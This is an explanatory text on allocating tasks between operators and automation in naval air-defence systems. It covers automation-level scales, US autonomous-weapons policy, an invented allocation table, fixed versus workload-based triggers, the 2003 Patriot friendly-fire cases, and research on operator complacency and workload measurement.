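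The fallback entry should follow from the same comparison between the harm of acting wrongly and the harm of doing nothing. An unidentified track can usually stay "unknown" for another minute. An escalatory action against an aircraft that turns out to be an airliner cannot be undone, so the system should treat a lack of response to such a request as a refusal.

### Whether levels freeze the allocation

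Some researchers object to level scales altogether. The National Academies cite Dekker and Woods (2002), Bradshaw and colleagues (2013) and the US Defense Science Board (2012) for the main criticisms. The critics argue that the scales lack a scientific basis, have little practical use and focus on fixed allocations. They also say the scales treat people and machines as interchangeable, as if a task stayed the same whoever did it.

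Kaber and Endsley rejected these criticisms in separate replies in 2018. They argued that the scales give a vague word like "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning by showing how a person and a machine can share control of a function. Researchers can use them to systematically study how automation affects situation awareness, workload and performance. Levels can also change during operation, and every designer has to decide how to share control anyway.

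Kaber and Endsley have the better case on fixed allocation. Working agreements show that the level entry can be a range and that a trigger can move the current level within it. The criticism about interchangeability is harder to answer with a level alone. When identification moves from CONSENT to VETO, the operator stops forming labels and starts checking alerts. Someone also has to catch up on the track before identification moves back. The designer has to add both jobs to the table, because the word "VETO" doesn't specify either.

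Kaber and Endsley's 2004 experiment is another reason to fill in more than the level of automation. The level mainly affected situation awareness, while the share of time under automation mainly affected workload. Triggers and hand-back conditions determine that share, so a designer who wants to relieve an overloaded operator should look at those entries first. If the operator has lost situation awareness, the level is the better place to start, though the National Academies warn that intermediate levels generally don't solve this problem.

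### What US policy requires

For rows that involve force, the designer also has to follow national policy. In the US, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but it sets no level of automation for this. The Cove, an Australian Army professional development website, gives comparable wording for Britain ("appropriate human oversight") and NATO ("appropriate levels of judgment and care").

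*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the directive also requires those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and rules of engagement. The authority entry should therefore show who authorises an action, who directs it and who operates the system, if these are different people.

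Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A designer has to apply this test to several rows of the table together. If software can select a target and the engagement can then start when a veto timer expires, the system meets the definition, even if the last step is labelled "human-approved". Senior officials must generally approve such systems before development and again before fielding, with exceptions that include some operator-supervised defences of crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks.

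A rule also covers the fallback entry. The system must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

These rules may change soon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. The 2023 text was still in force in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. A designer should check for a newer version before finalizing the table.

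CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the definition to cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. If the Department of Defense agreed, the directive could apply to the correlation, identification and threat assessment rows as well as to engagement.

### A complete table for one track

The invented table below covers the whole workflow for a ship with an identification operator, a warfare officer and a commander. The first half shows who does each task and at what level. A lock means that the task stays with a person and that silence never counts as approval.

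| Task and unit | Performer | Supporter | Authority | Normal level (bounds) | Lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlate sensor readings, whole picture | Software | Operator | Officer | SYSTEM (fixed) | No |
| Notice changes in behaviour, one track | Software | None | Officer | SYSTEM (fixed) | No |
| Classify, one track | Operator | Software | Operator | CONSENT (CONSENT to SYSTEM) | No |
| Identify, one track or formation | Operator | Software | Operator | CONSENT (CONSENT to VETO) | No |
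| Confirm "hostile", one track or formation | Officer | Operator | Officer | ADVICE (fixed) | Yes |
| Send a standard radio warning, one track | Operator | Software | Officer | ADVICE (ADVICE to VETO) | No |
| Interpret the reply, one track | Operator | Officer | Operator | No automation | Yes |
| Assess the threat, one track or group | Officer | Software | Officer | ADVICE (ADVICE to CONSENT) | Yes |
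| Decide whether to engage, one track or group | Commander | Officer, software | Commander | Evidence only | Yes |
| Carry out the approved response | Software | Officer | Commander | VETO (fixed) | No |
| Assess the result | Officer | Software | Officer | CONSENT (fixed) | Yes |

The entry for the commander's decision is "Evidence only" because even ADVICE would put a recommendation one key press away. The Dutch scale has no step below ADVICE, so the designer has to add one.

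The second half covers the hand-offs. "High workload" means the operator's estimated workload has passed the upper limit, and "low workload" means it has stayed below the lower limit for two minutes.

| Task | Trigger | Information passed | Hand-back | If nobody responds or the software fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlate | None | None | None | Show the separate readings and warn the operator |
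| Notice changes | None | None | None | Warn the operator that lane alerts have stopped |
| Classify | High workload | Evidence and current type | Low workload | Track stays unclassified |
| Identify | High workload, or no identity at 40 miles | Evidence, current label, unanswered calls | Low workload | Track stays "unknown"; alert the officer |
| Confirm "hostile" | Operator or software proposes the label | Evidence for and against | None | Track stays "suspect"; alert the commander |
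| Send a warning | High workload | Track, wording, radio channel | Once the warning is sent | Alert the officer |
| Interpret the reply | None | Recording of the warning and the reply | None | Play the reply to the officer |
| Assess the threat | None; high workload raises the level to CONSENT | Evidence and differences between the pictures | None | Alert the commander |
| Decide whether to engage | None | Evidence, uncertainties, possible responses without a ranking | None | Call the named deputy; no engagement |
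| Carry out the response | Commander's explicit yes | Track, approved response, its limits and expiry | Response ends, someone stops it or the approval expires | Stop and ask again |
| Assess the result | Software reports that the response has ended | What happened and the latest readings | None | Result stays "unknown"; any further action needs a new decision |

Under this table, silence does not count as permission to act, so the ship is undefended if a missile is approaching and neither the commander nor the deputy responds. A crew that expects such attacks may need a separate row for incoming missiles, in which the commander authorises automatic defence beforehand for a limited time and area. That row would need its own legal and safety review.

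The 40-mile trigger can still cut short an operator's wait for a radio reply. The designer could let the operator postpone the trigger once, by one minute. An aircraft at 480 knots would then reach 32 miles before the software labelled it.

### Checking the table

Feigh and Pritchett's *Requirements for effective function allocation* gives five tests for a finished allocation. The first is that each person or machine can perform every function it is assigned. The table passes this test if the capability ratings are right, because the software never has to interpret a reply or confirm a hostile label.

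The second test is whether each party can perform all its functions at the same time, and the warfare officer's workload makes this a problem. Suppose the operator becomes overloaded and the software takes over ten tracks. It proposes "hostile" for three of them, and two pilots' replies go to the officer because the operator hasn't dealt with them. At one minute each, these five extra jobs take the officer five minutes, in which an aircraft at 480 knots covers 40 miles. The hand-off has moved the overload from the operator to the officer. The designer could give a second officer authority over some of these jobs, or include the officer's workload in the trigger.

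Third, the allocation must require only a reasonable amount of teamwork. Every hand-off in the table comes with information that someone may have to read. If ten tracks return at once, each with a 20-second summary, the operator needs more than three minutes to catch up, and new tracks may arrive in that time. A single summary for all the unchanged tracks would take much less time.

Fourth, the allocation must suit the way the work changes over time. The National Academies cite Feigh and Pritchett's warning that changing the level of automation can suddenly raise workload or interrupt people at a bad moment. The two-minute wait before a hand-back prevents neither problem if all the tracks then return together during a radio call. The hand-back entries should therefore specify that tracks return two or three at a time, after any radio call has ended.

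The last test is whether the designer chose each allocation deliberately. A "None" in the table is a decision, but an empty cell usually leaves the task to whoever notices it. The table also lacks a row for who may change its limits during the mission. Without one, an overloaded operator might raise identification to SYSTEM and forget to lower it again. The designer should add a locked row that gives the commander this authority and sets an expiry time for every change.

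## What goes wrong when the same trigger always causes the same hand-off

Under the completed table, the software takes over identification when the operator's estimated workload passes a limit or when a track reaches 40 miles without an identity. Because workload is hard to measure, a designer might want to drop the workload trigger and rely on range alone, which would make the rule purely fixed. The software returns each track to the operator two minutes after labelling it, so that a person is watching every aircraft that comes close.

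### One rule on two watches

In this invented example, every aircraft flies in like the earlier one, reaching 40 miles ten minutes after it appears. The operator normally needs one minute to identify a track.

On the quiet watch, the operator is again waiting for a radio reply when the only aircraft crosses the 40-mile line. The software labels it "suspect" because of its flight path, and the pilot answers a few seconds later. The operator now has to correct the label and tell anyone who has already seen it. The rule created work by taking over a task from someone who had very little to do and didn't need help. De Greef and Arciszewski instead want automation to scale itself down when things become quieter.

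On the saturated watch, three aircraft appear every minute for ten minutes, starting at minute 0. The operator takes them in order.

| Minute | Appeared | Identified by operator | Labelled by software | Still without identity | Returned to operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| 9 | 30 | 9 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| 14 | 30 | 14 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| 19 | 30 | 19 | 11 | 0 | 7 |
| 21 | 30 | 19 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

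By minute 9 the operator has 21 tracks waiting, but the rule has not triggered because no unidentified aircraft has reached 40 miles. It first triggers at minute 14, by which time the operator is identifying aircraft at 40 miles, down from 112 miles for the first one.

The returned tracks cause a third problem. By minute 19, when the operator finishes the last new track, seven tracks have come back and the operator has not yet looked at any of them. Each came back when it was 24 miles, or three minutes, from the ship.

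Changing the range would solve one problem but create another. At 80 miles, the first hand-off on the saturated watch would come at minute 7, but the operator on the quiet watch would have five minutes instead of ten to identify an aircraft.

### Foreseen events and average operators

Somebody has to think of a fixed trigger's condition in advance. Planners can match such triggers to current tactics, but *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* points out that they can do this only for events they anticipate. The 40-mile rule suits a single aircraft that the operator has overlooked, but its designer did not anticipate thirty aircraft at once.

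Rules can also interact. The commander's rules for the Aegis combat system, known as doctrine, are few and "non-expert" so that planners can understand their consequences. The system also has a fully manual mode. Even so, Parasuraman and colleagues warned in 1992 that the rules might have unforeseen effects in a complex environment.

Suppose a ship has the 40-mile rule and a second rule that prepares a missile for any "suspect" track within 50 miles. Each rule is reasonable alone, but together they prepare a missile against an aircraft whose pilot answers the radio a few seconds late.

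Designers who use a fixed trigger also make an assumption about the operator. Barnes and Grossman described one type in 1985 that automates the less important display work when a critical event occurs, so that the pilot can focus on the most important tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues note that this assumes the event always pushes the pilot's workload past its upper limit. They add that automation designed around the average pilot wastes the skill of a better one, who still has spare capacity. By the same reasoning, it comes too late for a tired pilot.

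The rule also doesn't account for the state of the machine. At 40 miles, it gives the track to the software whether the ship's sensors are working well or an enemy is jamming them. A designer can add a condition for jamming only if they anticipate it.

### Help at the wrong time

Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, called much of it "clumsy" in 1988 because it added work when the crew was already busy or helped when they didn't need it. His best-known example involves the flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along its route. If air traffic control changes the runway during the final descent, the crew has to reprogram the computer minutes before landing. Parasuraman and colleagues report that pilots usually switch the system off at that point and fly the approach by hand.

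The 40-mile rule times its help badly on both watches. It helps the operator on the quiet watch, when there is little to do, and returns tracks to the operator at the busiest point of the saturated watch.

A person who takes work back from automation may need time to catch up, even if he is not overloaded. In a 1988 paper on fighter cockpits, which Parasuraman and colleagues quote, McDaniel estimated that a pilot who continuously watches an automated function can step in about one second after it fails. A pilot who is doing something else needs several seconds, because he must first work out what has happened. Some aircraft would not survive that delay, so their pilots must keep watching, and the automation frees none of their attention. The ship's operator has minutes to respond but must catch up on seven tracks.

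A fixed trigger can work well if its condition closely tracks workload. In one experiment, air traffic controllers had a lighter workload when a descent-planning aid came on only when traffic exceeded a threshold than when it was on all the time. Range is a much poorer guide to workload, because whether an aircraft is at 40 miles has almost nothing to do with how many others the operator is handling.

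### Why people stop checking

If software always does a task, people tend to check the software's work less. Morrison's 1993 collection reports an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which participants without pilot training used a desktop flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any malfunction the software missed. Participants detected more than 75 per cent of malfunctions when they monitored the gauges themselves, but only about 32 per cent as a backup to the software. The drop appeared after about 20 minutes. Experienced pilots' detection rate fell less, from about 70 to 55 per cent.

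In a related experiment, participants missed more of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant, whether high or low, than when it changed during the session. Constant reliability seems to encourage people to stop checking for failures.

The effect of monitoring on error detection may depend on the task. Wickens and Kessel found in 1981 that people who only watched a tracking task detected failures more slowly than people who were controlling it. Fuld and colleagues found the opposite in 1987 with a sorting task. People caught more errors when they believed a computer was doing the sorting. However, the "computer" was a replay of each participant's own earlier work, so they were seeing the hard cases a second time.

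Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested temporarily giving the task back to the person as a remedy. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions on the same kind of simulator, with software monitoring the engines. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, regardless of performance. In a second group, only participants whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard took it over, and the control groups never did.

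All the groups detected few failures during the first 40 minutes. Two groups then did the task manually for ten minutes. After the software resumed monitoring the engines, those two groups detected significantly more failures than the control groups.

Morrison's collection includes figures from an earlier account of this experiment, or of a very similar one with four sessions. The standard was 57 per cent. In the first ten minutes after the software resumed the task, the groups that had taken over detected an average of 60 per cent of malfunctions, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the control group. The gap narrowed over the remaining blocks.

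The 1996 paper calls both methods adaptive, but the first used a fixed trigger, because everybody got the task back at the same time. This method improved monitoring as much as the performance-based one did. The experiment is therefore good evidence against fixed-owner allocation but provides none against fixed triggers. If the only aim is to keep people alert, a timer may be enough. On the ship, the operator could identify every track by hand for ten minutes each hour, provided someone can cancel the exercise when the watch is busy.

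### What people lose when the software fails

These experiments mostly compared a task with and without automation. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, to find out what happens as automation increases. They counted a system as more automated if it worked at a higher level or covered later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

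Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by results, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Without ties, the formula is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Three degrees of automation form three pairs. τ is 1 if performance improves at every step and −1 if it worsens at every step. τ was then averaged across the experiments.

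| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally helped in routine work and hurt after a breakdown. The workload result was borderline, and individual experiments gave conflicting results. The numbers measure how consistently results moved in one direction, not by how much, so −0.34 does not mean that people performed 34 per cent worse.

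The pattern was stronger in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action, with τ at +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues looked for this boundary after seeing the main results, and six experiments are too few to show exactly how much it matters. The finding still gives designers a reason to be more careful with a hand-off that includes choosing the response than with one that only labels a track.

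Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the 18 experiments in a reply to Kaber, have reservations about using such data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, whose behaviour they regard as essentially unpredictable. Onnasch and colleagues also compared amounts of automation rather than triggers. Their results suggest what a team loses if the software fails after a hand-off, but they apply equally to fixed and adaptive hand-offs.

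### Patriot in 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, used preset rules in combat. It has two modes, semi-automatic and automatic, which John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes in an essay for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017). During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The system had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley counts 11 engagements by US units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against these aircraft.

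The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the nine ballistic missiles came amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. The two errors amount to about one for every 20,000 flights, though many of those flights may never have come near a battery. Because there were so few real missiles, even this low rate meant 18 per cent of the US engagements were against friendly aircraft.

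The Tornado case shows how a rule can fail in conditions its designers had not planned for. According to Energy Daily, the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry named the system's generic criteria for anti-radiation missiles as a contributing cause. No Iraqi aircraft were flying, so such an attack was unlikely, but the system had no Iraq-specific data to account for this.

The battery was also in "autonomous mode", according to FlightGlobal (2004), and a second FlightGlobal article explains that vital parts of its communications system were still on their way to the Gulf. "Autonomous" here seems to mean cut off from other units, because people still decided whether to fire. The newly trained operators believed they were defending themselves and followed existing procedures.

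Training was a wider problem. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. The table separates the faults that investigators and analysts reported.

| Kind of fault | What they reported | Source |
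|---|---|---|
| Identification equipment | The coded radio system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly | Defense Science Board |
| Identification equipment | The Tornado's set had probably lost power | FlightGlobal |
| Identification equipment | The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used | Energy Daily |
| Shared picture | Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar aircraft could not reliably combine their tracks | Defense Science Board |
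| Classification | Earlier tests had revealed misclassified tracks, but developers had not fully fixed the problem | Hawley |
| Training | Crews practised rote drills more than judgement | Hawley |
| Allocation | Designers paid little attention to which tasks automation left to the operators, or whether they could do them | Hawley |
| Allocation | The protocol gave operators too little control for a sky full of friendly aircraft | Defense Science Board |

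Only the last two rows are directly about allocation. The Defense Science Board also cautions that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. Hawley says the operators largely did what Patriot's culture had taught them ("Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question"), so he doesn't put most of the blame on them.

These accounts of Patriot show the danger of using preset criteria in a different kind of war from the one they were written for, with a crew that has learned not to question them. They don't show that command posts need adaptive allocation, because none of them attributes the firings to a trigger that ignored the crews' workload. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, along with better identification and a better shared picture. A workload trigger could have made things worse if it had given more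 of the decision to software that was misclassifying aircraft.

### The case for fixed rules

A crew can learn the 40-mile rule in one sentence and practise it until everyone knows what will happen at 41 miles and at 39. Testers can check it thoroughly because its two conditions, whether the aircraft is inside 40 miles and whether it has an identity, make only four combinations. Adding three bands of workload and three of performance would make 36, and testers would also need people at each level of workload and performance. After an accident, investigators can replay the track and see whether the rule worked as intended. With an adaptive trigger, they also need a record of what the software estimated about the operator at that moment.

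Fixed rules can also reduce work during combat, as Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge in the case of Aegis, because planners have already made some of the decisions. A commander can change the rules to suit the mission. Patriot's criteria, though still fixed, would have suited the war better if they had reflected the absence of Iraqi aircraft.

Billings and Woods made the main argument against adaptive systems in 1994. As *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* reports, they warned that users may be unable to predict what a truly adaptive system will do. Automation already makes it harder for people to follow events, and automation that starts unexpectedly could make it harder still. The 2007 paper notes that several simulation studies found evidence to the contrary, but says it is unclear whether their findings would hold in practice.

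Frequent switching may also hurt performance. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, participants could hand a tracking task to the software for two minutes at a time in some sessions, while in others the computer decided when to switch. In preliminary results, performance got worse as the number of switches rose. People who were struggling may simply have switched more often, but the result is a reason to be wary of an adaptive trigger that reacts to every small change.

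When hand-offs are predictable, a crew may rehearse only the expected case. Hawley uses Klein and Pierce's term "experiosclerosis" for crews who believe they are ready for combat because they are good at routines. According to Hawley, the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot training to include confusing scenarios with surprises that nobody had briefed. A crew with a fixed range rule could practise the same way, with thirty aircraft arriving at once or software that labels an airliner "suspect".

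Recent planning advice includes both approaches. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) gives six guidelines for teams of people and software agents. One recommends adaptive task allocation, because static allocation may become increasingly ineffective when conditions change quickly. Another recommends prepared routines, including simple decision rules, "plays" that set out a coordinated response in advance, and training with realistic scenarios. The guidelines come from a literature review and two expert workshops, so they are informed opinion, not a test of the combination.

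A hand-off can have an adaptive trigger and still follow a fixed routine. On the example ship, workload would determine when the operator gives up some tracks, but the software would always follow the same rules for which tracks to take first, how to mark them and how to return them. The crew could rehearse this routine, although they still could not know exactly when it would start.

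## Choosing triggers that respond to workload and performance

No instrument measures workload directly, so adaptive systems infer it from signals such as reply time, heart rate or display clutter, and hand off a task when the signal passes a limit. These signals can also change for reasons unrelated to workload, so the choice of signal affects when the system will hand off a task unnecessarily or fail to hand one off.

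### Five kinds of trigger

Researchers usually sort triggers into five families, a division that de Greef and Arciszewski take from Wilson and Russell.

| Family | What it measures | How fast it reacts | How it misfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical events | Something outside the operator, such as a track crossing a range | At once | Fires when the operator is coping, and misses overload that builds up without the event |
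| Operator performance | Errors, missed signals or reaction times | After performance has dropped | Boredom also lowers performance, and extra effort can hide overload |
| Physiology | Brain activity, heartbeat, breathing or eyes | Seconds to minutes late | Lighting, stress or harmless effort can give the same reading |
| Models of the operator | Load predicted from the tasks and the situation | Possibly before the load arrives | Gives a tired operator the same prediction as a rested one |
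| Hybrids | Two or more of the above | Depends on the parts | The parts can disagree |

Critical events are the fixed triggers that adaptive systems often keep as a backup.

Many laboratory studies give participants an extra task and treat declining performance on it as a sign that the main task is using up their capacity. An extra task isn't feasible on a ship, so the measure has to come from the operator's real work. Rusnock (2013), in *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling And Evaluation Of Adaptive Automation Invoking And Revoking*, points out that performance declines under low workload as well as high. The same drop in performance can therefore mean that an operator is overloaded and needs fewer tracks, or is bored and may need more.

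Physiological signals are available even when the operator is thinking and not touching the controls. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, used electrical activity from the scalp to switch a tracking task between manual and automatic control. They calculated an index of engagement from the signal's power in three frequency bands:

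engagement = 20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

The system updated the index every two seconds, but each value covered the previous 20 seconds. Ten seconds after a sudden rise in demand, half the data would still come from before the rise.

De Greef, Lafeber and colleagues (2009), in *Eye Movement as Indicators of Mental Workload to Trigger Adaptive Automation*, recorded students' eye movements during a simplified naval task at low, normal and excessive load. The average time that the eyes rested on a track distinguished all three loads, rising from 249 milliseconds at low load to 288 at normal load and 335 under overload. Pupils were wider at normal load than at low load, but did not widen significantly more under overload. A trigger based on pupil size might therefore detect the change from low to normal load but miss the change from normal load to overload. The speed and length of the eyes'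 jumps did not differ between loads.

Even the resting times would make a poor trigger if every operator had the same limit, because they rose by only about 40 milliseconds from one load to the next, while the standard deviation between people was over 100 milliseconds. The system would first have to learn each operator's normal values. Rusnock reports a study by Wilson and Russell in which physiologically triggered help improved performance on a drone task by 50 per cent with individual limits and 35 per cent with limits from the group average. Equipment is another obstacle, as the eye tracker failed for four of the 18 students even though they were sitting still in a closed room.

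Physiological triggers can also complicate handing work back to people. In a 2004 study by Hjortskov and colleagues, which Rusnock cites, participants' heart rate recovered during eight-minute rests but their blood pressure did not. A system using heart rate would have returned their work sooner than one using blood pressure.

Even an accurate reading of an operator's state does not settle how to respond. Pütz, Mertens and colleagues (2024), in *Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance*, treat mental effort as the link between physiological signals and performance, but an operator who is making a great effort may still be performing well. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, argues that detecting a change in an operator does not establish what the change means, how it will affect the work or whether automation should intervene.

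Models of the operator can give earlier warning. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes a helicopter system that identifies the crew's present and future tasks and workload and adjusts its help to match. For ships, *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control* (de Greef and Arciszewski, 2007) suggests projecting each track's course forward to count how many tracks will enter an operator's sector in the next few minutes. The prediction will be wrong if the aircraft turn away.

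Hybrid triggers combine signals because each signal is ambiguous alone. Rauffet classifies workload from both physiological and behavioural data. The Dutch naval design combines a model of the load with measures of performance and needs no sensors on the operator.

These families mostly describe the person handing over the task, but the software receiving it also matters. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) cites a different classification, by Feigh and colleagues, that includes triggers from the system and the environment. Like the 40-mile rule, a trigger based only on workload does not test whether the software can do the job, so it needs a separate check.

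### Help with everything, or with one track

In the Dutch design, the load-based trigger starts "global aiding", which relieves an operator who has too much to do overall. The range trigger starts "local aiding", which deals with a single track that needs attention soon.

A track may need local aiding because the operator was distracted, focused too narrowly on something else, or decided earlier that the track didn't matter. The trigger is the time left to act, which designers can usually convert into a distance from the ship. De Greef and Arciszewski suggest using the range at which every track should have an identity, the range at which the crew should have engaged a hostile missile, and the minimum range of a weapon, inside which the crew can no longer use it.

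The operator may also be delaying on purpose, as with the radio reply, so the authority entry should limit what local aiding may do. On the example ship, a person still decides whether to engage, so the missile trigger could alert the commander but not open fire.

Local aiding is meant to be rare because global aiding should normally leave the operator enough time for every track. If the range trigger fires several times on most busy watches, the limit for global aiding may therefore be too high.

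### Estimating load from the tracks

To estimate how much work the situation imposes, the Dutch design uses Mark Neerincx's cognitive task load model, which has three factors.

Time occupied is the share of the available time that work takes up. A common rule is that people should be occupied for no more than 70 to 80 per cent of it. Task-set switching is the effort of switching from one task to another. Moving from classification to engagement probably takes more effort than moving between two tracks that both need classifying. The level of information processing is how much thought the work needs. Practised, almost automatic actions need the least, applying a known rule needs more, and reasoning about an unfamiliar situation needs the most.

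The model places these factors on the three axes of a cube. Overload is in the corner where all three are high, underload is in the opposite corner, and the best working range is in the middle.

The combat management system holds data that can serve as proxies for these factors. More tracks mean more time occupied and more switching. The 2007 paper uses the track's identity as a proxy for the level of information processing.

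| Identity of the track | Expected kind of thinking |
|---|---|
| Friendly, neutral, or still waiting for a first look | Practised routine |
| Hostile | Applying rules |
| Unknown, suspect or assumed friendly | Reasoning from knowledge |

Hostile tracks rank below unknown ones here because the crew has procedures for them. A later chapter by the same researchers puts hostile tracks in the most demanding group, because a hostile aircraft may not intend to attack and someone has to judge whether it will. The later ranking fits peacekeeping better, since crews there rarely have a simple rule for handling a hostile track.

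The eye-tracking experiment also tested this model. Eighteen university students monitored, classified and identified every track within 38 nautical miles of a simulated ship, and engaged any that dived towards it. Each student completed three scenarios and rated their workload from 1 to 5 every 100 seconds.

| Scenario | Tracks | Tracks that behaved as hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Underload | 9 | 1 |
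| Normal | 19 | 7 |
| Overload | 34 | 16 |

The students' ratings rose significantly at each step. This supports using the number and behaviour of tracks to estimate load, at least for large differences. But the total number of tracks and the number of difficult ones rose together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. A designer who wants to count a difficult track as two or three easy ones would need a further test, such as comparing two sets of 19 tracks, one with 7 difficult tracks and the other with 14.

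### Slow replies and differing pictures

The load model estimates the amount of work but not how well a particular operator is coping with it. The Dutch design assesses coping through the signals that the operator gets when the two pictures of a track differ. The system measures how long the operator takes to confirm or change the label after each signal, and how many differences are waiting.

In the 2007 paper, de Greef and Arciszewski tried out a trigger based on reaction time, using recordings of warfare officers at a new workstation. One officer took 32.9 seconds on average to acknowledge a signal, with a standard error of 3 seconds. The trigger was the sum of the average and the standard error, so the system would offer more help whenever the officer took longer than 35.9 seconds to acknowledge a signal.

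In one scenario with 21 signals, seven replies were slower than the limit, twelve were faster than the normal band and two fell inside it. The trigger would therefore have fired for a third of the replies, even though data from this scenario helped set the limit. The standard error is a poor basis for the limit because it describes how precisely the average is known, not how much individual replies vary. The trigger would fire less often with a limit based on the standard deviation or on the average of several replies.

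The signals were also unevenly spaced. In the middle of the scenario, more than seven minutes passed with no new signal on the plot, and then five came within seven seconds near the end. During that gap, the system would have had no new information about the officer's performance.

The number of differences between the two pictures can fill some of these gaps, because it grows as the operator falls behind, even if the operator answers nothing. But a difference may also mean that the operator has considered the evidence and disagrees with the software. The system should therefore separate reviewed differences from unreviewed ones, because only the unreviewed ones suggest a backlog. De Greef and Arciszewski found too few signals to rely on either measure alone, so they combine both with the load model.

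### What the naval runs showed

They examined this combination with four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy. Performance improved with the adaptive system in the main experiment, but the runs without it are more useful for judging the triggers because no hand-offs changed the operator's load.

Each person worked alone through 20-minute scenarios of two types, traditional warfare and a search for smugglers with a possible terrorist attack. The smuggling scenarios had a larger share of ambiguous tracks. They also had more tracks waiting for a first look and more differences between the pictures that needed attention, and operators answered identification signals more slowly. The two types differed most in the first few minutes, in both the number of difficult tracks and the number of signals.

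The operators' own workload ratings, however, did not differ significantly between the two types. De Greef and Arciszewski think the operators kept their workload comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk of leaving other tracks unidentified. One operator said his rating should have been 5 much of the time because he had not finished all the work. A trigger that relied on ratings would have missed the backlog. A physiological trigger might have missed it too, if the operators were making no extra effort.

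Rank also made a difference, with warfare officers leaving more signals waiting than the assistants did in the harder scenarios. Officers are trained to concentrate on possible threats and normally have an assistant for the easy tracks, so a long list of waiting signals may mean something different for them. Limits should therefore depend on the operator's role.

These results are better evidence for the choice of signals than for any particular trigger. The experiment wasn't designed to test the load model, and the scenarios differed in other ways besides their share of ambiguous tracks. Ambiguous tracks may also produce more disagreement between the software and the operator regardless of how busy the operator is. The runs do not show how often a combined trigger would have fired at the right moment.

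They do suggest how to read load and performance together:

| | Performance is normal | Performance is falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimated load is low** | Change nothing | Check for distraction or boredom; alert the operator |
| **Estimated load is high** | Keep watching, because effort or a narrower focus may be hiding a problem | Hand off tracks |

When the evidence is mixed, a designer can choose a milder response than a hand-off. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* recommends the least intrusive response that works. Weak evidence justifies only further monitoring, and moderate evidence might justify simplifying the display or postponing a minor task. The system recommends moving a task only when the evidence is strong and the consequences are severe.

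### Why a single threshold makes tasks bounce

When the same workload limit triggers both the hand-off and the hand-back, tracks can move back and forth between the operator and the software even if the situation outside the ship is steady, because each hand-off lowers the load that triggered it. Suppose the limit is 45 and the operator's load is 50. The software takes over tracks worth 10 points, so the load falls to 40. The system then returns the tracks, the load goes back to 50 and the cycle starts again.

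The example table combines two of the remedies Rusnock describes, a lower limit for hand-back and a wait until the load has stayed low. The system can also keep the automation on for a minimum time. Clamann and colleagues used separate limits in 2002, starting the automation when performance fell one standard deviation below a preset average and stopping it when performance rose one standard deviation above. Another remedy is to measure less often, but the system then takes longer to detect real overload.

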